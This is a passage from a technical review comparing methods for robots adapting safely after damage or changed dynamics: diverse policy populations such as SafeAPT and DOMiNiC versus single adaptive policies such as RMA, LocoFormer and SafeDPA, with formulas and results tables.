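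- A four-jointed arm, moving in a plane, had to reach a target while avoiding four unsafe regions. It didn't know the lengths of its own links.
- A Kuka industrial arm had to hit a puck to a target with a stick, without knowing the friction of the table.

They then repeated the hockey task on a real Kuka arm, using a whiteboard as the table and placing the target 10 cm from the safety boundary. The robot used the repertoires from the simulated task.

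They compared SafeAPT with two reduced versions. One trusted the simulated safety scores and never corrected them, and the other built its repertoire under only one set of dynamics. A third baseline used constrained Bayesian optimisation directly on the policy parameters, without a repertoire. The table shows the average number of violations per run, with 15 runs of 20 trials for each simulated task and eight runs of 15 trials on the real arm:

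| Method | Lander | Planar arm | Simulated hockey | Real hockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.0 |
| Simulated safety scores never corrected | 2.20 | 0.93 | 15.73 | 4.4 |
| Repertoire built under one set of dynamics | 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 3.0 |
| No repertoire | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.72 |

SafeAPT had the fewest violations in every test. On the real arm, it also earned an average reward of 0.97 out of 1 before any violation, compared with 0.89 and 0.79 for the reduced versions and 0.43 for the method without a repertoire. That method broke the limit less often than the reduced versions, but it did the task poorly.

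The averages don't show how many runs included a safety violation, but the mean and spread for the planar arm imply that five of its 15 runs had one each. In simulated hockey, there was one violation in 300 trials. The real arm had none in 120 trials, but these came from only eight runs, too few to rule out a violation in up to 31% of runs at the 95% confidence level.

The most informative comparison is with the version that never corrected its safety scores. Although those scores were already the worst results over several simulated frictions, this version broke the limit in 79% of its trials in simulated hockey when the friction was different, and in 29% on the real table. This is direct evidence that a policy can pass a safety check in simulation and still break the limit elsewhere. It also weakens the suggestion that an operator could make a varied population safe by deleting dangerous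 policies in advance.

This version chose shots greedily for reward and never learned from its violations, so it could keep choosing similar shots that came close to the target but too near the edge. The full method learned from each trial which shots to avoid. The 79% therefore doesn't mean that most policies in the repertoire were unsafe.

Testing under several dynamics helped too, since a repertoire built under only one led to 3.0 violations per run on the real arm. But no experiment isolated the effect of varied policies. The version without a repertoire also lacked the simulated scores and had to search far more parameters, so its poor reward could have come from any of these differences.

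### What someone has to specify

SafeAPT protects only against dangers that the safety score measures. In the hockey task, the score measured the puck's distance from the edge, so a shot in which the stick struck the table hard would count as safe if the puck stayed far enough from the edge. None of the violations in the real test involved damage to the arm. An operator who worries about falls, hot motors and collisions would need a score for each that the robot can measure.

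Someone also has to choose the range of dynamics for the simulator. Kaushik and colleagues mention joint damage as one possibility, but their tests varied only gravity, link lengths and friction. If the range leaves out the change that occurs, the simulated scores may be badly wrong. The robot can correct them after a few trials, but one of those trials may break it.

More recent evidence suggests that simulated safety may be a worse starting point than simulated performance. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies for a Franka robot arm in simulation and on the real arm, over twelve combinations of policy, scene and test condition. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.91, but safety violation rates had a correlation of only 0.09. The same kinds of mistake occurred in both settings, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer, but not equally often. SafeAPT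 uses a distance, which may transfer better than a violation rate, but the result still supports learning about safety on the robot, as SafeAPT does.

The tasks were also short, with episodes of 5 to 15 seconds, too little time for a motor to overheat or a joint to wear out. The real arm stood on a fixed base and could try again after a bad shot, unlike a walking robot that has fallen over. Kaushik and colleagues did not test whether SafeAPT can find a new gait for a damaged robot without letting it fall.

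### Safe search since 2025

Researchers working on damaged walking robots have recently adopted some of this caution, but not a strict safety limit. For example, Grillotti and colleagues used a constraint to keep their quadruped upright during training, but did not apply it to the search after damage.

Kim's simulated hexapod also uses cautious estimates. After its first trial, it prefers gaits whose predicted survival score, minus 0.35 times the uncertainty, is at least 0.70 out of 1. Under the same bell-curve assumption as in SafeAPT, a multiplier of 0.35 would allow up to a 36% chance that the true score is below the threshold. If no untried gait meets this threshold, the robot tries the one with the highest cautious estimate. Kim claims no formal safety guarantee, but found in tests during development that handling uncertainty this way was the clearest source of the method's gains.

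*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search by training a single policy with domain randomisation and penalising it for entering states where what happens next differs between the simulated versions. On a real race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped, its policies stayed within the safety limits without any training on the hardware. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the limits in simulation but broke them on both robots, much as SafeAPT's uncorrected version did. SPiDR's guarantee holds only if the real system is close enough to the simulated ones, which a robot with a missing leg may not be.

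*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) introduces Dejavu, which records episodes from a safe policy operating on the real system and uses them to estimate how a new policy would have done. If the operating policy takes an action with probability 0.2 and the new one would take it with probability 0.3, the record counts 1.5 times as much. Dejavu deploys the new policy only if a cautious estimate of its safety cost is below the limit. In three simulated benchmarks, it stayed within its allowed rate of unsafe policies and earned more reward than the other safe methods.

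Dejavu would be hard to use for choosing a damaged robot's gait. The weights multiply over an episode, so 20 steps with a weight of 1.5 give a total weight of about 3,300. The estimate then depends on a few rare episodes, and the method works best for small changes to the operating policy. Recordings of a trot contain little information about a three-legged hop. Dejavu also assumes that the dynamics stay fixed and that a safe policy is already running, but damage changes the dynamics and may leave the robot without a safe policy.

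SafeAPT could still use Dejavu's way of limiting total risk. Tangri and Calliess point out that if every test has the same chance of error, the guarantee for a long series becomes worthless. They therefore cap the total chance of error and give each successive test a smaller share of it. In the simplest version, test k gets a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), and these shares never add up to more than 1.

With a total risk budget of 5%, SafeAPT could allow a risk of 2.5% on the first trial, 0.83% on the second and 0.012% on the twentieth. κ would then have to be about 2.0 on the first trial, 2.4 on the second and 3.7 on the twentieth. This need not rule out many policies, because each trial also reduces the uncertainty that κ multiplies. The total risk would stay below 5% even if the trials were not independent, but only if the Gaussian process predicted the risks correctly. Dejavu's test doesn't need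 such a model because it uses the recorded costs directly.

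## Diverse skills on walking robots: limits set during training

SafeAPT screens a finished repertoire, but most researchers who have run varied policies on physical legged robots set limits during training so that fewer dangerous policies arise. They usually train one network with a latent variable z and call its behaviour for each value of z a skill. Most of their experiments test whether these skills run on an intact robot, and only a few test whether they help when the dynamics change.

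### What happens without limits

Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, trained policies for the four-legged ANYmal robot without any task reward. When they rewarded only movements that revealed z, the simulated robot fell and rolled around a little, and training never got past this stage because it is hard for an ANYmal to get up again. Ending the episode whenever the body touched the ground was enough for the robot to learn to walk. A penalty for bumping the hips and shanks improved the gait further, but it was still much less stable than with the full set of penalties, which also covers energy use, joint speeds, abrupt actions, and the height and tilt of the body.

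Xu and colleagues warned that a diversity reward might produce a quadruped that rolls along the ground. The result is consistent with that warning, but their policies also receive a task reward, which would discourage rolling.

Speed was another problem. LSD, the baseline in the HaSD tests, uses an encoder φ that places each state on a two-dimensional map. It rewards each step for moving across the map in the direction of z:

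r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Distances on the map may not exceed the real distances between states, so the robot can earn more only by moving further. Nearly every policy therefore runs as fast as it can. Atanassov and colleagues instead use

r = 1 / (1 + σ · ‖N(φ(s′) − φ(s)) − z‖²)

where N is the number of steps in an episode and σ is a constant. The length of z now sets how far the robot should go. Suppose z has length 10. Under LSD, a robot that covers 50 units of the map in the right direction earns five times as much as one that covers 10. Under the new reward, covering 10 units gives an error of zero and the highest possible reward, while covering 50 gives an error of 1,600.

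In simulation, the new policies had a wide range of speeds, while almost all policies trained with LSD or its successor METRA were fast. A METRA policy sent to a target overshot it several times and then fell over, while the new policy slowed down and stopped there. The formula doesn't guarantee low speeds, because a short move on the map can be a long one in reality. Atanassov and colleagues rely on the penalties to favour standing still over moving fast for no reason.

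### A separate limit for each kind of reward

DOMiNO requires each policy's total reward to stay close to the best policy's, so a policy can make up for rough movement by doing the task well. Suppose the best policy earns 100 for the task and 100 for safe, smooth movement. A minimum of 80% of that total would allow a policy that earns 100 for the task and 60 for movement.

DOMiNiC, the method introduced in *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality*, prevents this by limiting each kind of reward separately. The Solo12 robot had six seconds to reach a target behind a box. In one experiment, each policy had to earn at least a set share of what an expert policy earned:

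- 90% of the task reward, for reaching the target and facing the right way;
- 80% of the regularising reward, which falls with high torques, abrupt actions, tilting, stalling and any contact other than with the feet;
- 70% of the style reward, for facing and moving towards the target with the joints near their usual angles.

Each limit has a weight set by its own Lagrange multiplier, as the task reward does in DOMiNO. The weight on diversity is 1 minus the largest of these weights. If the three limits have weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the weight on diversity is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so breaking one limit is enough to make training focus less on diversity.

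In simulation, looser limits produced more variety. The regularising reward, which contains the safety terms, was the hardest to hold at a chosen level, perhaps because it multiplies several terms together. The limits also apply only to averages, so a policy that matched the expert for four fifths of an episode could earn no regularising reward in the remaining fifth and still meet the limit.

### Choosing which variables should vary

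Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, let the designer divide the state into groups, such as the robot's position, turning rate, height and tilt. Each group has its own part of z and its own diversity reward. For a group that uses DIAYN's reward, this is, apart from constants,

rᵢ = log q(zᵢ | sᵢ) − 0.1 · log q′(zᵢ | s₋ᵢ)

where sᵢ is the group's variables and s₋ᵢ is the variables in all the other groups. The first term rewards the robot when a discriminator can guess zᵢ from the group it is meant to control. The second penalises it when another discriminator can guess zᵢ from the rest. For example, the part of z that sets the turning rate should not also change the robot's height.

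Position and turning rate suit different rewards. With DIAYN's reward for both, the policies had a spread of 1.4 in position and 1.8 in turning rate. With METRA's reward for both, the spreads were 8.8 and 0.3. With METRA's reward for position and DIAYN's for turning rate, they were 8.8 and 1.0.

Designers can control what varies by grouping variables or by using DiR's state filter. With groups, they name the variables whose differences earn a reward, whereas the filter hides the variables that may vary. DiR only stops rewarding other differences, while the second term above also penalises unwanted side effects. Like the filter, grouping doesn't forbid dangerous movements, so it also needs other rewards or penalties.

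The designer still has to guess which differences will matter. The main groups that Cathomen and colleagues used describe how the body moves, whereas DiR's filters targeted the legs directly. Groups based on body movement are convenient for an operator who wants to steer the robot, but two policies can move the body differently while relying on the same legs, and then a broken leg may disable both.

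Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, also divide the state into groups, but use them to stop policies from earning a high diversity reward through trivial differences. They trained 100 policies for the Unitree A1 quadruped. Each of three discriminators predicts which policy is acting, one from the body's linear and angular velocity, one from its tilt, and one from the joint angles and speeds. The diversity reward is the average over the three discriminators.

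Suppose all 100 policies stand still and upright with their legs bent differently. A single discriminator given all the observations can identify each policy, so the reward reaches its maximum, log 100 or 4.61. With three discriminators, only the one given the joint observations can tell the policies apart, so the average reward is a third of the maximum, 1.54. The policies also have to move or tilt differently to get a higher reward.

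The experiment showed the same problem. With a single discriminator that saw all the variables, the reward rose fastest, but most of the policies stood still in different poses. The policies covered 22.2% of the measured range of velocities and tilts, compared with 58.7% for the three discriminators. The best single discriminator, which saw only velocity and tilt, reached 49.6%. This measure ignores joint angles, so it misses much of the variety among the standing poses, though those poses would not help a robot that has to walk.

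Cui and colleagues add fixed penalties for torque, collisions, abrupt actions, bouncing and rocking. They did not test what happens without them.

### Style and symmetry

A penalty that applies equally to every policy can suppress useful variety along with dangerous behaviour. Cathomen and colleagues therefore add a style reward for standing still in a stable posture, and vary its weight during training. The network receives this weight as an input, so an operator can later increase it to make the robot revert to standing. Penalties for high torque, exceeding joint limits and turning upside down still apply to every policy.

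In simulation with five training seeds, the style reward cut the share of steps with forbidden thigh contacts from 4.04% to 0.03%. Shank contacts fell from 0.75% to 0.12%, and contacts with the main body from 0.46% to zero. These drops are partly expected, because the style reward includes a large penalty for exactly these contacts. The robots trained without it still had the other penalties, so the comparison doesn't show what unrestricted training would do. Scores for how well the robot's movement matched z rose from 0.27 to 0.68 for position and from 0.56 to 0.72 for turning rate, so the policies didn't become harder to tell apart.

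Cathomen and colleagues also use the symmetry of the ANYmal robot, which looks much the same if one swaps left and right, front and back, or both. Training adds mirrored copies of every recorded step, with z mirrored as well, so a policy that turns left has a counterpart that turns right. This made the policies easier to command, since the robot turned equally well in both directions, but did not speed up training or improve the scores.

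Symmetry could help after damage, because a gait that spares the left front leg would have a counterpart that spares the right one. But when Cathomen and colleagues added a group for each foot's position, the robot did not learn to lift individual feet. Without the mirrored copies, it learned to lift only one foot, whereas a robot that might lose any leg would need to be able to lift any of the four.

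The limits also covered only the robot's own posture and joints. When the researchers put a 10 kg box in the simulation and rewarded variety in the box's position, the robot learned to move it by ramming it. Robots in a simulation with obstacles did not learn to avoid them.

### What the intact robots did

All four groups trained in simulation and then ran policies on a physical robot without further training:

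| Work | Robot | Behaviour on the robot | How the paper documents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atanassov and colleagues | ANYmal | Reached two targets in turn and stopped at each | Plot of position, without an average error |
| DOMiNiC | Solo12 | Got past an 18 cm high box by jumping onto it or going round either side | Pictures and video |
| Cathomen and colleagues | ANYmal-D | Walked, turned, tilted and crouched on command, sometimes in combination | Pictures and video |
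| Cui and colleagues | Unitree A1 | Performed a selection of learned movements | Pictures |

None of the four studies reports how many attempts failed or how often the robot fell, and none includes hardware tests of policies trained without the limits. Cui and colleagues call the execution "reliable and robust", but don't say how many of their 100 policies they tried. The results show that some varied policies can run on real robots, but not what share of a population is safe, which matters to an operator who has to try every policy.

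It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the limits, because DOMiNiC, Cathomen and colleagues, and Cui and colleagues also used domain randomisation and random pushes during training. Atanassov and colleagues describe their penalties in the main text as needed only for smoother and more attractive movement, but in the appendix as necessary for success on hardware.

All four tested deployment, not adaptation. Transfer from a simulator changes the dynamics somewhat because of the reality gap, but nobody broke a joint, added a load or searched the population for a policy that still worked.

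### Changing the dynamics of a real robot

The main exception is URSA, which Grillotti and colleagues tested on a damaged quadruped. Before the robot was damaged, URSA also earned higher returns on it than DayDreamer, which learns a single policy, so learning varied skills did not make normal walking worse. But this comparison and the damage tests each used only two runs.

URSA's safety limit during training is loose because upright moments can make up for falls. Grillotti and colleagues score how upright the body is and set the cost of each moment at 0.7 minus this score. The expected sum of costs, with later ones counting slightly less, must not exceed zero. If a fully upright robot scores 1 and a fallen robot scores 0, their costs are −0.3 and 0.7. Ignoring the weighting over time, a robot could then lie on the ground for 30% of an episode and still meet the limit. For a separate test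 of speed control, they used a cost that never goes below zero, which prevents this offsetting. They report neither the number of falls during the five hours of training nor a run without the limit.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, changed the load on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Their network has no reward for being different. Instead, z stands for a reward function, and the network learns to act well for many of them, which produces a large family of policies. Training maximises

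F(s, a, z) · z + λ_D · Q_D + λ_R · Q_R

The first term is the predicted return for the reward function that z represents. Q_D predicts how closely the movement will resemble motion-capture recordings of people, and Q_R predicts future penalties, such as those for pushing a joint to its limit. Because training favours movement like that in the recordings, the range of behaviour depends on what people did in them. Li and colleagues report that the robot recovered from kicks and shoves, and stood up again after they pulled it to the ground.

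They then fixed a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso and had it try to stand on one leg. The robot lost its balance and hit something within five seconds with the original z, but balanced for more than 15 seconds with a new z and the same network parameters. They found the new z with the cross-entropy method, which tries many values near the original, keeps the best, and draws the next batch around those.

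Here, a different policy from the same network clearly coped with a change on the physical robot. But Li and colleagues say the search used a simulator, so someone had to know about the weight and model it. Few-shot adaptation with SMERL or DOMiNO needs no such model. Training had also varied the masses of the robot's parts, so extra weight was not an entirely new kind of change.

A person can also make the choice. Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, argued that behaviours from an automatic diversity reward might not be useful and would be hard for people to adjust. They gave a quadruped's network eight inputs with plain meanings, including the timing of the feet, the stepping frequency, the height of the body, the width of the stance and how high the feet lift. The total reward is

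r = r_task · exp(0.02 · r_aux)

where r_aux is zero or negative and falls when the gait departs from the requested settings or moves roughly. The total therefore stays positive whenever the task reward is, and the robot never gains by giving up on the task to avoid penalties.

The network trained only on flat ground, but an operator could adjust the robot's gait on other terrain. On a slippery surface, the robot could sprint with quick steps but not with slow ones. On stairs, it needed slow steps and a high foot lift. A wide stance with low steps withstood shoves to the legs, while the gait used for sprinting failed. No single gait was best everywhere. The operator could see the stairs and choose a gait to suit them, but would not be able to see that a motor had lost half its strength.

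## The alternative: one policy that adapts

The robot can often detect such a loss. If it commands a joint to turn by 10° and the joint turns by only 5°, the motor is probably weak or the load heavy. Engineers can therefore train one policy under many dynamics and let it use this information to adjust as it acts, instead of having the robot try a list of candidate policies.

### Estimating the physics from recent movement

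Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this idea, Rapid Motor Adaptation, in *RMA* (2021). They are a different team from the one behind SMERL.

1. A simulator varies 17 physical quantities, e: the mass and position of a load, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder network compresses them into eight numbers, z = μ(e).
2. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder together with a policy that receives z along with the state and its own previous action.
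3. A real robot can't measure e directly, so a second network, the adaptation module φ, learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, or half a second of movement. The simulator supplies the correct z, and φ learns to reduce the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖².
4. On the robot, φ updates its estimate 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second. The parameters of both networks stay fixed.

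During step 3, the simulated robot walks using φ's own estimates. These are poor at first, so φ's training data includes stumbles as well as smooth walking.

The result is also a family of policies, since each value of z produces different behaviour. With SMERL, the operator finds a good z by trying several, while a robot using RMA calculates one from its recent movement. A weak motor and a heavy load can share the same z if both need the same stronger command, so the estimate doesn't have to identify the cause of the problem.

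In simulation, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, close to the 76.2% for a policy given the correct z and above the 62.4% for a single policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation. Another method, which searched for a good z by running the policy in the test environment, succeeded in only 41.7% despite using 40,000 samples, because the physics changed about once a second, faster than the search could adapt. Choosing a policy from a population by trial would probably have the same problem when friction or loads keep changing, though less so with permanent damage such as a broken leg.

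A real 12 kg quadruped using RMA carried loads of up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although training included loads only up to 6 kg. It crossed an oily patch in 90% of attempts. But Kumar, Fu and colleagues varied motor strength by only 10% either way in training and did not test a broken joint, so their results provide little evidence about how RMA handles damage.

### Locked legs, missing calves and heavy loads

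*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) does test damage. It trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy is a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It chooses each action from a long record of past states, without estimating z as a separate step. The record can reach back about 18 seconds and is kept after a fall. In training, each simulated robot practises for a random time, in which it may fall and start again, before a final attempt.

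Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, stay closer to RMA. Their second network estimates physical quantities that a person can read, such as each joint's range and the mass of the trunk, from 0.4 seconds of movement. The table compares tests on physical robots:

| Work | Change | Time to adapt | Success rate | Without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
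| Liu and colleagues | Quadruped, one knee locked | 2–3 s | Not reported | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Quadruped, lower legs cut off | 7–8 s | Not reported | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Two-legged robot without ankle motors | Walked on third trial | Not reported | – |
| Li, Ai and colleagues | One leg limited to 30% of its range | 0.4 s | 80% | 20% |
| Li, Ai and colleagues | One leg limited to 10% of its range | 0.4 s | 30% | 0% |
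| Li, Ai and colleagues | 2.5 kg load | 0.4 s | 70% | 30% |
| Li, Ai and colleagues | 5 kg load | 0.4 s | 50% | 0% |

The times are not directly comparable. For LocoFormer, they are how long the robot took to walk again, though a figure caption in the paper gives "tens of seconds" rather than 7–8 for the robot with cut legs. The 0.4 seconds is how long the estimate took to settle after a sudden change. The success rates come from ten trials per condition, with the change present from the start.

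LocoFormer's hardware results are demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues don't say how many attempts failed. They also report simulation scores for ten robots the policy had not trained on. The policy's average score for distance covered towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.96 initially and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Policies trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99. These scores measure distance, not the share of successful runs, and all ten robots were intact.

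The abstract of the paper by Li, Ai and colleagues describes stable walking with a "fully locked leg", but in the tightest condition with reported numbers, where 10% of the range was left, the robot failed in seven of ten trials. The baseline is also weak, because it was a policy that had learned to rely on a description of the robot's body and was now given the description of a healthy robot. In RMA's simulated tests, switching off the adaptation module in this way cut success to 52.1%, ten percentage points below a policy that had never had such an input. A policy trained with domain randomisation alone would have been harder to beat.

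Even less history can be enough for a specific fault. Gravina and colleagues gave their 68 kg quadruped's policy only three time steps, or 0.06 seconds, to infer that a motor had lost power. Most of the benefit came from adding one earlier step to the current one. The real robot kept walking on flat ground after a rear knee lost power, but again the paper gives no success rate.

Some policies that control many different bodies need a description of each one. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) controls robots with two, three and four legs using one policy that takes each robot's description file as input. After an accident, someone would have to work out what had broken and edit the file.

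### Safety while the policy adjusts

A robot that adapts as it acts doesn't have to try a series of poor candidates, but it can still fall or hit something while its estimate is wrong. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, reduce this risk by making the robot avoid actions whose outcome is uncertain. Their method, CARL, has no policy network. It trains several dynamics models on varied simulated environments, uses them to predict the results of possible action sequences, and carries out the first action of the best one. The score of a sequence A is

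R(A) − λ · g(A)

where R is the predicted reward and λ sets the degree of caution. To get g, CARL finds the share of the models that predict a catastrophe at each step and adds up these shares.

Suppose a car can take a corner tightly for a reward of 10 or widely for a reward of 7. Two of five models predict that the car will hit the kerb at one step of the tight turn, and none predicts this for the wide turn. With λ = 10, the tight turn scores 10 − 10 × 0.4 = 6, so the car takes the wide one. As it drives, it retrains the models on what happens, and their predictions about which turns are safe converge.

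One test resembles the damage experiments. A HalfCheetah trained with a random joint disabled in each environment, then had ten episodes to adapt to a disabled front foot, which it had not trained with. A catastrophe was counted when its head touched the floor. CARL reached a reward of about 1,400 with the fewest catastrophes. The same kind of model without the caution term reached nearly 1,200. RARL, the adversarial method from the SMERL tests, also reached nearly 1,200, but it had a catastrophe in every episode and needed 20 times as many training episodes. These rewards are the best of the ten episodes, averaged over ten runs, so they overstate typical performance. All of CARL's tests were in simulation.

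Xiao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, add a safety filter to a policy that adapts in much the same way as RMA. Their method, SafeDPA, also learns a dynamics model that uses the current estimate of the physics. The designer supplies a function h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit, such as the distance to an obstacle. At every step, the filter changes the policy's action as little as possible so that

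h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − η) · h(current state) + ε

η limits how quickly the robot may approach danger, and ε is a margin for prediction errors. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.02 metres, a car one metre from an obstacle must be at least 0.92 metres away after the next step. A car 0.2 metres away must stay at least 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2 metres away, so it may not get any closer.

The filter provably keeps the robot safe if ε is larger than the combined worst-case error of the dynamics model and the physics estimate. Xiao and colleagues admit that exact bounds on these errors are difficult to find. The filter also needs at least one available action that meets the condition. A car can usually brake, but a quadruped that has begun to tip over may have no safe action left.

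They tested SafeDPA on a small radio-controlled car that had to get past an obstacle, sometimes dragging an object it had never pulled before. The figures are the share of safe runs:

| What the car dragged | SafeDPA | SafeDPA without real data | RMA trained with a collision penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 34% | 25% |
| Box | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Chair | 100% | 45% | 25% |

SafeDPA averaged 88%, about 2.7 times the 33% for RMA with a penalty. The abstract gives this as a 300% increase, which would mean four times as high. A quarter of the runs with no load were still unsafe, so the proof's conditions can't have held in every no-load run.

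Xiao and colleagues got much of the gain by correcting the models with real driving data before the test. They collected about 20,000 steps, or roughly 17 minutes at 20 steps a second, by driving in circles with no obstacle nearby. This is easy for an intact car, but a legged robot would have to collect the data before it was damaged, because its operator wants to avoid walking it for 17 minutes on a broken leg.

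A proof of safety may also cover less than an operator needs. *SafeAdapt* (2026) introduces a method for adapting a policy to a new task while provably keeping it safe in the original one. The method did this in simple test environments such as Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice. A damaged robot has to stay safe under new dynamics, but the guarantee applies to the original task.

### A comparison on equal terms

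| | Diverse population | One adapting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for training | Usually one environment; some methods also need a behaviour descriptor, a filter or a return threshold | A simulator that varies the physics, and a range for each variation |
| Needed after the change | A way to measure the return | The robot's usual sensors |
| Trials on the changed system | 8 in a typical hexapod search, 100 for DOMiNO, 200 for DiR | Usually none; LocoFormer sometimes needs a few |
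| Exposure to bad behaviour | Every poor candidate that the robot tries | The time until the robot adjusts, and any error that remains |
| Changes nobody prepared for | Depends on whether the population contains a suitable policy | Depends on how far the network generalises |

As the second row shows, adapting policies need a reward only in training, so they suit tasks where nobody can score an episode on the real machine. CARL is a partial exception because it plans with the reward function, though it can apply that function to predicted states.

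Trying other policies can reduce performance more when the old gait still works fairly well, as it did on Kim's hexapod with locked joints, where it scored 0.42 out of 1, compared with about 0.10 after the robot lost all or part of a leg. An adapting policy can keep most of its old gait and change only what the fault requires. But it has no fixed list of gaits that an operator could watch on the healthy robot beforehand, as they could with ten separate policies. LocoFormer's robot with cut legs, for example, began to walk with large swings of its thighs, which nobody had specified.

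For changes outside the training range, the evidence is mixed for both single adaptive policies and diverse populations. RMA coped with a load twice the heaviest in its training. LocoFormer's training set had no three-legged robots, but it varied joint limits and motor control widely, so it may have partly covered the case of a stiff knee. CARL trained on poles of length 0.4 to 0.8. When the length was 1.5 or more, it and nearly every rival method failed in nearly every episode. All five SMERL policies also did badly under the strongest force.

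*Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026) compares an ordinary PPO policy with a network whose connection strengths keep changing while it acts. Both trained on simulated four-legged robots with all legs intact or with one front shin shortened. The PPO policy earned more reward than the network with the damage seen in training, but the network earned more when a rear shin was shortened instead, though it had six times as many training steps.

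No known experiment runs a diverse population and a policy like RMA's or LocoFormer's on the same changed robot. The baselines in Kumar and colleagues' SMERL tests do not estimate the physics as they act, and neither does the single policy in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*. Kim cites RMA as a method for handling terrain and loads, not permanent damage, and does not test it.

Grillotti and colleagues made the closest comparison, testing URSA against DayDreamer after damage, and URSA usually did better. But DayDreamer learns on one robot, without the training in varied physics that prepares RMA and LocoFormer for a change, so the result doesn't show how URSA would compare with them.

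Results from separate benchmarks can't settle the question either. The hexapod's speed with a missing leg and the Go2's 80% success with a stiff leg come from different robots, faults and definitions of success. A fair test would give both approaches the same simulator and computing budget, include faults that the adapting policy had not trained on, and count every fall from the moment of damage. It should also include a population trained under varied dynamics, because a designer can combine the two approaches.
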